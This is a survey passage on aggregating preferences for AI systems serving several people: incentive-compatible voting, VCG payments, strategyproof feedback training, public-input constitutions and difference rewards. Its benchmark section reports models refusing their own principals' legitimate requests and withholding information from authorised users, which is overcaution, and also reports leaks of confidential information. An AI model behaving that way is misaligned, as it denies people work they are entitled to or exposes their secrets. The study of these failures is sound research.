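Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these methods to the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language models' responses. Standard training, maximising total welfare and letting a random annotator decide each left some people worse off than random choices would. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because they protected a small number of people whom the other methods would have harmed. The researchers calculated these results from estimated preferences and did not retrain a language model. They also reduced each response to 15 features. If those features leave out something people care about, a limit on harm may fail to protect those people.

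## One agent serving several principals who may misreport

Social welfare functions and reward models can only use the preferences people report. If people know how an agent will use their reports, some may get a better result by lying. A procedure is incentive-compatible if nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

### A profitable lie

Suppose five people vote on the assistant's nightly task. Two vote for parcels and two for reports. The fifth, Eve, likes meetings best, then reports, then parcels. Ties go to the task the assistant did the night before, which was parcels. If Eve votes for meetings, parcels and reports tie, so she gets her last choice. She does better by voting for reports, which then win three to two.

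Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from everyone's rankings without chance. If people can hold any ranking and at least three options can win, either one person always decides the result or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. Like Arrow's theorem, this concerns what can happen under some set of preferences, not how often it does. To gain by lying, Eve also needs to know roughly how the others will vote.

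Standard reward training has the same weakness because it implicitly uses the Borda rule, as Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) note in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the earlier example with five annotators, answer b won with 7 points to answer a's 6. If two of the three annotators who rank answer a first falsely report that they prefer c to b, then b falls to 5 points and a wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of training a hidden ballot.

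The theorem doesn't apply if people's preferences have a suitable structure. When Ann, Ben and Cara chose a spending limit, their favourites were £50, £100 and £500, and the middle one won. Ann can't lower the result by naming £10, because £100 would still be in the middle, and naming more than £100 would only raise it.

Chance helps a little, because the firm could draw a name at random and follow that person's wishes, which gives nobody a reason to lie. But Gibbard proved in 1978 that every incentive-compatible rule that uses chance is, in essence, a lottery over simple rules in which either one person chooses from a fixed menu or only two options can win.

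### Letting people act first

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies an agent that learns what people want by watching them act. Each person first acts for themselves and receives the payoff from that action. The agent then infers everyone's preferences from these actions and does whatever maximises the sum of their utilities. A single person would share the agent's goal and want it to learn their true preferences, but when there are several people, each has a reason to act in a way that shifts the agent's choice towards the outcome they prefer.

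In a follow-up with the subtitle *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe person *i* as choosing an action aᵢ to maximise

βRᵢ(aᵢ) + Rᵢ(the agent's action)

where Rᵢ is how much person *i* values an action, and β is how much their own action matters relative to the agent's. If β is 0, people's actions are just votes, and Gibbard's results apply.

For example, suppose three people each spend a day on a task of their choice. The assistant then takes over the most popular task, drawing lots if there is a tie. Ann values the three tasks at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people pick her second and third choices. If Ann picks her favourite, all three tasks tie, and the lottery is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she picks her second choice, that task wins and is worth 0.4 to her. So if she cares only about what the assistant does, she gains by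 misleading it. But if her own day matters equally (β = 1), picking her favourite is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while misleading the assistant is worth only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80.

Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in votes of this kind, where each person's utilities add up to 1, lying is sometimes worthwhile under a third of all possible preferences when β is 0, and under a ninth when β is 1.

A game is called collegial if people get a large enough part of their rewards through their own actions. Let β measure how much those actions contribute. If everyone values actions in whole numbers from 0 to M, a person loses at least β by acting against their own interest and can gain at most M by influencing the agent. Honesty is therefore best when β is greater than M, however the agent uses what it learns. If values needn't be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest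 gap between anyone's best action and their next best. Someone who is almost indifferent between the two loses very little by choosing the second, so β may have to be very large.

This is a demanding assumption. With values up to 10, people's actions must matter more than ten times as much as the agent's, so the guarantee is least useful when the agent makes the bigger decision. The actions must also have real consequences for the people who take them. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating racist comments within a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages would have had consequences for their senders.

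Honest actions also reveal only what each person likes best. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total, but neither would pick it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that people choose repeatedly. The agent rewards a person only for options they haven't chosen before, so impatient people work down their lists from the top. Options chosen earlier get more points, and the agent then picks an option with probability proportional to its points. With *m* options, the best possible total is at most a constant times √(m log m) times the total this method achieves on average.

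### Charging people for their influence

Another way to make lying costly is to charge people for changing the result. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, asks everyone how much each option is worth to them in money and chooses the option with the highest total. Each person then pays

(the most the others could have had without this person) − (what the others get from the chosen option)

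Suppose Ann values option X at 30, while Ben and Cara value option Y at 20 and 15. Each values the other option at 0. Y wins by 35 to 30. Without Ben, X would have won, and Ann and Cara would have had a total value of 30. With Y they have only Cara's 15, so Ben pays the difference of 15. By the same reasoning, Cara pays 30 − 20 = 10. Ann pays nothing because she doesn't change the result.

Honesty is best because Ben's value for the chosen option, minus his payment, equals everyone's total value minus the most the others could have had without him. Ben can't affect what the others could have had without him, and the mechanism maximises the total if he tells the truth. If he claims that Y is worth 200 to him, he still pays 15. If Ann claims that X is worth 40 to her, X wins, but she pays 35 for something worth 30 to her.

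People may find it hard to put an exact price on an option. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) considers households that a grid operator pays to shift their heating or laundry to other times. Each household compares pairs of options, and its answers are used to estimate its costs and calculate VCG payments. Because the estimates contain errors, a household may gain slightly by lying, and an honest one may lose slightly by taking part. Both amounts shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons per household, so halving them takes about four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that costs are linear in known features.

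The mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion. If Ben and Cara each claim that Y is worth 31 to them, Y would win with only one of their claims, so neither pays anything. They could do this even if Y were really worth only 1 to each of them, and the group would lose 28.

Another problem is that the money has to leave the group. If Ann, Ben and Cara shared the 25 equally, Ann could claim that X is worth 34 to her. Y would still win, but Ben and Cara would pay 19 and 14, and Ann's share would rise from 8.3 to 11. If nobody benefits from the money, the group is left with 35 − 25 = 10, whereas choosing X without payments would have given it 30.

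Finally, the mechanism uses willingness to pay to measure how much an option matters. Ann may offer 30 because she is rich, while Ben and Cara offer less for something they badly need because they can't afford more. Fickinger and colleagues raise this objection to schemes in which voters pay to express strong preferences.

### What honesty costs in feedback training

Developers could also pay annotators to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes VCG-style payments for fine-tuning and older peer-prediction methods, which reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) counts a method as truthful if honest workers gain more influence or payment in the long run than they would by misreporting. Small payments may make annotators careful, but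 they probably won't deter someone who strongly wants to change how the model behaves.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study what is possible without payments, which they consider impractical in many applications. They prove that under one recent training method designed for diverse preferences, a single annotator who misreports can, in the worst case, leave the group with almost none of the available welfare. But with *k* annotators, no method that removes the incentive to misreport can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited data.

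Suppose each of ten annotators has a favorite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. If one annotator decides, they will choose their own favorite, so the average utility is 0.1, whereas the compromise would give 0.99. This is true whether the same annotator always decides or the developer draws a name. A rule that always chooses between the same two answers can do even worse, since both may be worthless to everyone.

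To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that a model can adjust each feature of its answers independently of the others. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature and takes the median. If five annotators value courtesy at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the median is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the annotator whose value is 1 claims 10 instead. Because the estimates may be wrong, the method chooses the model whose worst result across the plausible medians is best. Annotators can gain less by lying as each provides more comparisons, as long as the comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour.

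With enough annotators and data, the method's average utility also approaches the best possible. But the proof relies on the median being close to the mean in a large group. If nine people value a feature at 1 and a tenth values it at −10, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.1, so the method would favour a feature that lowers total welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in a different way, by having the model choose between only two answers at a time. People vote on each choice separately, and all that counts is which answer they prefer, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Voting for the answer they like less can only make that answer more likely. The developer can follow the majority or copy the vote of a randomly chosen person. Because a trained model's answers are partly random, a single model can match the average effect of choosing a person at random,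 either exactly or as closely as we like.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can greatly reduce total welfare. Letting Ann or Ben decide at random, for example, halved theirs. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random choice can do arbitrarily badly when a few people strongly oppose something that most people slightly prefer. With the ten people just described, a model that copied a random person would include the feature 90% of the time. Compared with including it half the time, this would lower total welfare by 0.4, and never including it would raise total welfare by 0.5.

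They also examined data on people's choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and language models' answers. In all four cases, random choice lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. The worst cases may therefore be uncommon, although four datasets are too few to establish how common they are.

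Standard reward training is incentive-compatible under some conditions. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, and the model faces the same mix of choices in training and in use, the model has the same average effect as a vote on each choice. The Borda example differs because the developer took the highest-scoring of three answers, so lying about b and c helped a to win. With reward training under these conditions, the same lie would make the model more likely to choose c over b, which the liar doesn't want.

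### When each principal sets its own incentives

In these cases, one system collects everyone's reports. If each principal instead sets incentives for its own agent, the incentives needed to keep one agent honest can depend on those the other principals choose. In 1982, the economist Roger Myerson gave an example in which no stable set of incentives exists. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) analyses this example.

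We can describe the example in terms of two firms, each with a specialist who privately learns whether method A or method B suits the firm's job. Each method is equally likely to be the right one. Each firm commits to a rule that picks A, B or a safe method, C, based on its specialist's report. A firm earns 6 from the right method, 5 from C and nothing from the wrong method, but the specialists' payoffs are different.

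| | Right method | C | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialist 1** | 1 | 0 | 2 if Firm 2 uses A or B, 1 if it uses C |
| **Specialist 2** | 1 | 0 | 1 if Firm 1 uses A or B, 2 if it uses C |

If Firm 2 always uses C, Specialist 1 has nothing to gain by lying, so Firm 1 can follow the reports and earn 6. Specialist 2 then has nothing to gain either, so Firm 2 follows the reports too. But this gives Specialist 1 a reason to lie, so Firm 1 goes back to C. Specialist 2 now has a reason to lie, so Firm 2 also goes back to C, and the cycle starts again.

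The firms can't escape this cycle by choosing at random, as players can in many games, because even a tiny chance that Firm 2 uses A or B makes Specialist 1 lie. A small change in one firm's rule can therefore make the other firm's rule unworkable.

Myerson relaxed his requirements for the principals. In his quasi-equilibrium, both firms can settle on C, because Firm 1 may pass up a profitable rule that the slightest change by Firm 2 would undermine. Roberson instead relaxes his requirements for the agents, letting them gain up to a small amount, ε, by lying. He proves that an equilibrium then exists under broad conditions, however small ε is. If ε is 0.1, Firm 1 can follow its specialist's recommendation half the time and Firm 2 can do so 20% of the time, with both using C otherwise. Each specialist could gain exactly 0.1 by lying, and neither firm can do better within that limit.

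As ε approaches zero, Firm 2 almost always uses C, while Firm 1 still follows the reports half the time. But at exactly zero, Firm 1 would want to follow them every time, and the cycle would resume. Roberson also proves that exact equilibria exist in a class of contests where one side's change affects the other's options only gradually. The lack of an equilibrium in Myerson's example depends on how we model the game. Roberson reports that Attar, Campioni and Piaser showed in 2023 that an equilibrium exists if principals can't count on agents to choose the response the principals like best.

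For firms that use AI agents, testing an incentive scheme in isolation may therefore not be enough, because a scheme that keeps one firm's agents honest could stop working when another firm changes its own scheme.

### How current models handle several users

Two benchmarks mentioned earlier test how language models deal with people who want different things. Both test whether a model follows a given ranking of those people, but neither tests whether it can combine their preferences fairly without one.

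The first is MUSES-Bench, by Yang and colleagues. It has 1,298 scenarios that test whether a model carries out the right instructions and 304 that test whether it selects the right requests, each with two to ten users. Another 216 scenarios test access to private information, and 216 test scheduling. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the strongest of the 26 models tested.

| Model | Selects the right requests | Carries them out | Protects information | Serves authorised users | Schedules meetings |
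|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed protected information, but it often failed to give it to people who were entitled to it. Protection also weakened in several models as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

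Yang and colleagues ran further tests on four older models to find out how much of the difficulty came from having several users. When one organiser answered for everyone in the scheduling task, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so keeping track of separate people was a large part of the problem. The effect on privacy varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less careful over a conversation when other users were present. GPT-5.2 leaked private information in 32% of conversations with an unauthorised user alone, but never in a group.

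Another test gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models to decide by authority. Three models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests it relied partly on seniority to decide who should win.

A language model simulated the users in the scheduling and privacy tests. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a weaker one, scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the exact success rates are weak evidence of how the tested models would do with real people.

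The second benchmark, Li and Shi's PrincipalBench, tests whether an agent stays loyal to one party while talking with another. Its 75 items cover six kinds of failure: revealing a secret, giving way under pressure, hinting that its principal is eager to settle, putting a secret into a document, exposing a third party's confidences, and refusing its own principal's legitimate request. Li and Shi ran 36 of the items with three sets of instructions and repeated the whole test five times.

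Average failure rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 75.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. The older Qwen3-32B, from the same developer, failed 16.5% of the time, so failure rates seem to depend on how developers trained each release.

Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for keeping an agent loyal, such as treating the other party as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify. In single runs, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%, because they made a model that already refused too much even more suspicious. The rules could also make an agent mistake its principal for the other party. In 12 cases designed to test this, the agent wrongly refused its principal nine times. Labelling each message with its speaker reduced this to three.

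Li and Shi tried several ways of training small models to leak less without refusing more. In a single run, the first round of training Qwen3-8B to imitate a larger model reduced both problems, but in repeated tests neither improvement could be distinguished from chance. No later round improved on the first in both respects, and reinforcement learning made the model refuse more without leaking less. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is structural, but their evidence is limited because most of it comes from models with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both protecting information and serving authorised users in MUSES-Bench, so the trade-off may be weaker in larger models, or when the agent has an explicit list of who may know what.

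## Writing a collective objective through deliberation and public input

In a deliberative process, people propose what the group should want, read one another's proposals, and may change their minds, whereas voting rules and reward models start from preferences people already have. The result is usually a text, such as a list of principles for an AI system, which developers can use in training or publish as a specification.

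### Collective Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. A model then compares pairs of answers against the same principles, and its choices replace human judgements about which answers are harmful. Developers normally write the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which members of the public wrote it instead.

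A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to vote on about 30 before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

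Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. Each statement's score, its group-aware consensus (GAC), is the product of the shares of each group that agree with it:

GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose the first group contains 70% of participants. One statement has the support of 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, while another has the support of 70% of each. The first statement is more popular overall, by 75% to 70%, but it scores only 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4), while the second scores 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). Like Nash welfare, the product falls sharply if one group does badly. It also counts both groups equally, whatever their size.

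*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that votes as a bloc, as long as the software detects the bloc, but it does much less for people scattered across both groups. A statement that a tenth of each group rejects can still score 0.81, however badly it would affect the people who reject it.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723. They merged similar statements by hand and turned each one into an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

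They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's emphasized impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. I wouldn't count this as a failure, since people may want an impartial assistant more than one that shares their politics.

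The experiment shows that a different constitution produces a different model, but not how closely the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) still listed whether such models follow each of their principles as an open question. The constitution also gave no guidance on what to do when two principles conflict.

### The Habermas Machine

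Participants in the Polis vote reacted to one another's statements but never worked out a common position. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, a system built to help people do this. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

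Each person in a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised drafts, which participants rank again.

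The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and earned a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so we can't tell how professionals would have done.

People agreed more after deliberating. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, and it rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions. Views converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

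People in the minority made up 29% of the average divided group. Judging by the text, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority's view more often than towards the minority's. If criticism gives an opinion extra weight, people may have a reason to exaggerate their objections.

Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of 200 people from the UK considered nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts and the system doesn't check facts, so a group could converge on a mistake. Participants never spoke to one another, which saved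 time but gave them little chance to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support this human side of deliberation.

### Several statements instead of one

If a group is deeply divided, a single statement that everyone accepts may have little substance. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants.

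Suppose five statements have to represent 100 people. A language model searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The process assigns this statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, then repeats the search with the other 80. This guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, which means that whenever 20 or more people would all rate some statement at least θ, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate that highly.

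This follows from the first round in which the process sets aside a member of such a group. Until then the whole group was available, so there was a statement that at least 20 people rated at θ or higher. The search must have found one at least as good, which everyone assigned to it rated at θ or higher. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those no participant thought of. But only one member of the group is guaranteed a statement they rate at θ or higher, and the others may be assigned statements they rate lower.

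The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly. In a trial on abortion policy, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted people's ratings with an average error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. Fish and colleagues used it to write five statements based on the views of 100 US residents, then showed the statements to a new sample of 100 people. In the new sample, 84 people felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

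In a sequel subtitled *The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes larger errors. With these errors, it protects a group only if the group is somewhat larger than its fair share requires and all its members would like another statement much better than the ones they got. They also limit the total length of the list instead of the number of statements. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority's view has to fill nine tenths of the space, because equal space would be misleading.

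Such a list describes disagreement better than one agreed text does. But if the statements conflict, a developer training a single model still has to choose between them.

### Predicting opinions that people never gave

All these processes rely on a small sample of people's opinions. In the Polis vote, 1,002 people could each vote on 275 statements, but they cast no more than 14% of the 275,550 possible votes.

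Konya, Qiu and colleagues, in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, study how to ask as few questions as possible and predict the remaining answers. They define data efficiency as *NK/n* for *N* people, *K* statements and *n* answers, which is about 7 for the Polis vote. Their model, STUMP, combines a language model with a latent factor model, which describes each person and each statement by a few numbers and predicts agreement from how well they match. For example, if almost everyone who likes one statement also likes another, the model can predict a person's view of the second from their view of the first. The language model helps STUMP generalize to new samples, subjects and languages. With their two methods of choosing questions, efficiency grows in proportion to *n*, so twice as many answers can cover four times as many combinations of people and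 statements. According to *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), participants in a later project by Konya and others ranked some of the statements, and the researchers similarly used these rankings to predict their views on the rest.

Efficiency is useful only if the predictions are accurate. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large group, but errors that consistently affect the same people do not. Suppose a fifth of participants form a second opinion group, and a model predicts the missing votes on a statement. It correctly predicts that 95% of the first group will agree, but it predicts 80% for the second group when the true figure is 60%. The error raises overall support by only four points, but it raises the group-aware consensus from 0.57 to 0.76, enough to put the statement into the public's constitution against the wishes of much of the smaller group.

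*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that a model may be less accurate for under-represented groups, people who struggle to put their views into words, and people who write in non-standard English. A public process may most need to hear from these people.

Choosing the best of many drafts makes the problem worse. If a system drafts 32 statements and picks the one with the highest predicted approval, it tends to pick one whose approval it has overestimated. Asking people to rate the finalists, as Tessler and colleagues did, can catch this error but can't recover a good draft that the predictions eliminated. The essay suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions about them, and asking more questions when the model is unsure.

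### Public input at OpenAI

OpenAI has sought public input on its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company uses the document in training and evaluation, so a change to it can affect models that people use.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They also explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements mainly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI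 adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model read the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the document.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the participants' criteria into a test for models. Participants had rated criteria from −10 to 10 for each prompt. The researchers published the full set along with a reduced set of up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes one criterion to avoid religious commentary unless asked and another to include relevant Islamic context. The reduced set includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced set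 often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They then asked 982 people to rank new answers. People preferred the answer with the higher score just over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about three quarters of pairs, so the scores predict the average opinion better than an individual's.

Models in the GPT-5 family generally met about two of the four criteria. This result measures how far the models agree with the participants, but not whether public input brought them closer. To test that, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of a model that differ only in the changes the public asked for, as Huang and colleagues did with their two constitutions. Neither OpenAI publication makes this comparison.

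### Moral graphs and full-stack alignment

A vote on principles shows what people support but not why. *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial of Democratic Fine-Tuning, a method meant to record people's reasons. OpenAI funded the trial, and the organisers chose 500 participants to represent the US population. Participants considered divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone asking for advice about abortion. They described the values they thought should guide the answer, then judged which of two values would be the wiser guide in that situation. These judgements formed a moral graph, which links each value to those that people consider wiser. Developers can then train a model on the values where these links end.

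*New paper on aligning AI with human values* argues that an explicit target like this is easier to audit than a reward model, because developers can trace unwanted behaviour to particular contexts. But people may disagree about which value is wiser, and the organisers then need a rule for combining their judgements.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning institutions as well as AI systems. Suppose someone joins a social network because they want closer friendships. The recommendation system records this wish as engagement, the company records it as daily active users, and only quarterly revenue reaches the market. An AI system that served the company perfectly could still leave this person scrolling for hours.

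Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor starting point because a choice looks the same whether it comes from a considered value, social pressure or addiction. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction, but they need a standard other than preferences to decide what counts as addiction. Principles written in ordinary language can be too vague to settle new cases. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate values from passing wishes and record how values support one another. For example, if a user asks for help with their health, an assistant might find out that the user cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible.

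The approach restricts what can count as a value, though it doesn't prescribe which values people should have. Somebody has to decide whether a wish is a value or a compulsion, and the person who has the wish may disagree. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### What the parties would agree to

Contractualism judges a decision by whether the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, take this as their ideal but point out that an AI system can't hold a negotiation before every decision. It could instead simulate the negotiation, consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that people have already agreed on. They propose choosing the method *m* that maximises the expected value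 of

Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is how much person *i* gains compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method.

For example, suppose an existing rule would give Ann and Ben gains of 4 each, a simulated negotiation would give Ann 6 and Ben 5, and a real negotiation would give them 6 each.

| Method | Product of gains | Cost | Result | Result if the gains are halved |
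|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 16 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Simulated negotiation | 30 | 10 | 20 | −2.5 |
| Real negotiation | 36 | 25 | 11 | −16 |

The simulation is best at first, but the rule is best if half as much is at stake. This makes sense, because a small decision doesn't justify a resource-intensive method. However, measuring the same gains on a different scale could also halve the numbers, and that shouldn't affect the choice. Subtracting a cost removes the product's advantage of not needing a common unit. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise their idea.

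A simulated negotiation also depends on predicted preferences, so it can fail in the same ways as other predictions. Even if it correctly predicts what people would have agreed to, they still haven't agreed to it. Levine and colleagues therefore consider real negotiation especially important in new situations that affect many parties.

### Who controls the process

Public processes can leave out many of the people who will use a system. The Polis vote included only Americans who already knew something about AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. Better recruitment can help. Tessler and colleagues got similar results from their representative assembly and from online volunteers. But even a perfectly representative sample gives no extra influence to the people most affected by a system.

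The essay on the Habermas Machine warns that large groups may also agree only on short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages, with participants able to check the statements at each stage. The method still needs testing, and a minority with two people at every table could lose most of its influence in the first round. Selecting principles by consensus similarly removes the contested questions on which a model may most need guidance.

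The organisers have considerable power even if they count every vote fairly. Huang and colleagues removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because their model could not report anything, but some participants may have wanted developers to add that ability. OpenAI chose the prompts its participants saw. Huang and colleagues argue that their own 21 statements probably made little difference among 275. They published their data and code so that others could check their decisions, but participants had no vote on those decisions.

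Finally, developers can ignore the result. OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt and did not check the final proposals with participants. They had some good reasons not to simply adopt what participants preferred. For example, people who judge one answer at a time may not consider that a permissive rule could allow political manipulation on a large scale. But a developer could use this kind of argument to reject almost any proposal. LaCroix argues that affected communities need lasting institutions through which they can contest such decisions, which a single survey does not provide. More modestly, developers could explain the risks to participants, ask them to reconsider, and publish the developers' reasons if the two sides still disagree.

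## Giving each agent a local objective that serves the common one

Once a group has a collective objective, its agents still have to act on it, often with little information and no chance to consult one another. A company that owns delivery robots, for example, has to decide what each robot should try to maximise. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call this an inverse problem, because the designer knows what the whole system should achieve and has to work back to an objective for each agent. Economists and biologists usually work in the other direction, from how individuals behave to what happens to the whole system.

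### Factored and learnable objectives

In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for an agent's private objective. It is factored if, whenever the agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, its own score rises exactly when the group's score does. It is learnable if the agent can detect the effect of its own actions, which they measure by the ratio

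(change in the agent's score when it acts differently) / (change in its score when the others act differently)

The two cars' objectives were easy to learn but not factored, because a car on the beach road could improve its own result by joining the other car on the motorway, even though this lowered the total.

One remedy is to give every agent the group's total as its reward. This is factored by definition, but in a large group it is hard to learn from. Suppose 101 robots each deliver a number of parcels that varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, and one robot finds a short cut that adds one parcel a day. The other 100 robots give the total a standard deviation of about 10. After the robot has used the short cut for 100 days, its average reward still has a standard error of about 1, as large as the short cut's effect. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock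 options, which usually motivate staff better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

### The difference reward

A difference reward pays an agent the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent's action:

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here G is the collective objective, aᵢ is agent *i*'s action, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, and cᵢ is a fixed default, such as being absent. The second term doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so any change in its action alters Dᵢ and G by the same amount, which makes the reward factored. The reward is also easier to learn from, because the subtraction removes much of the variation that other agents cause. In the robot example it removes all of that variation, so a single day gives the robot as precise a measurement as 100 days did before.

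VCG payments rely on the same idea, since they leave each person with the group's total minus an amount that person can't affect. Wolpert and Tumer named their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

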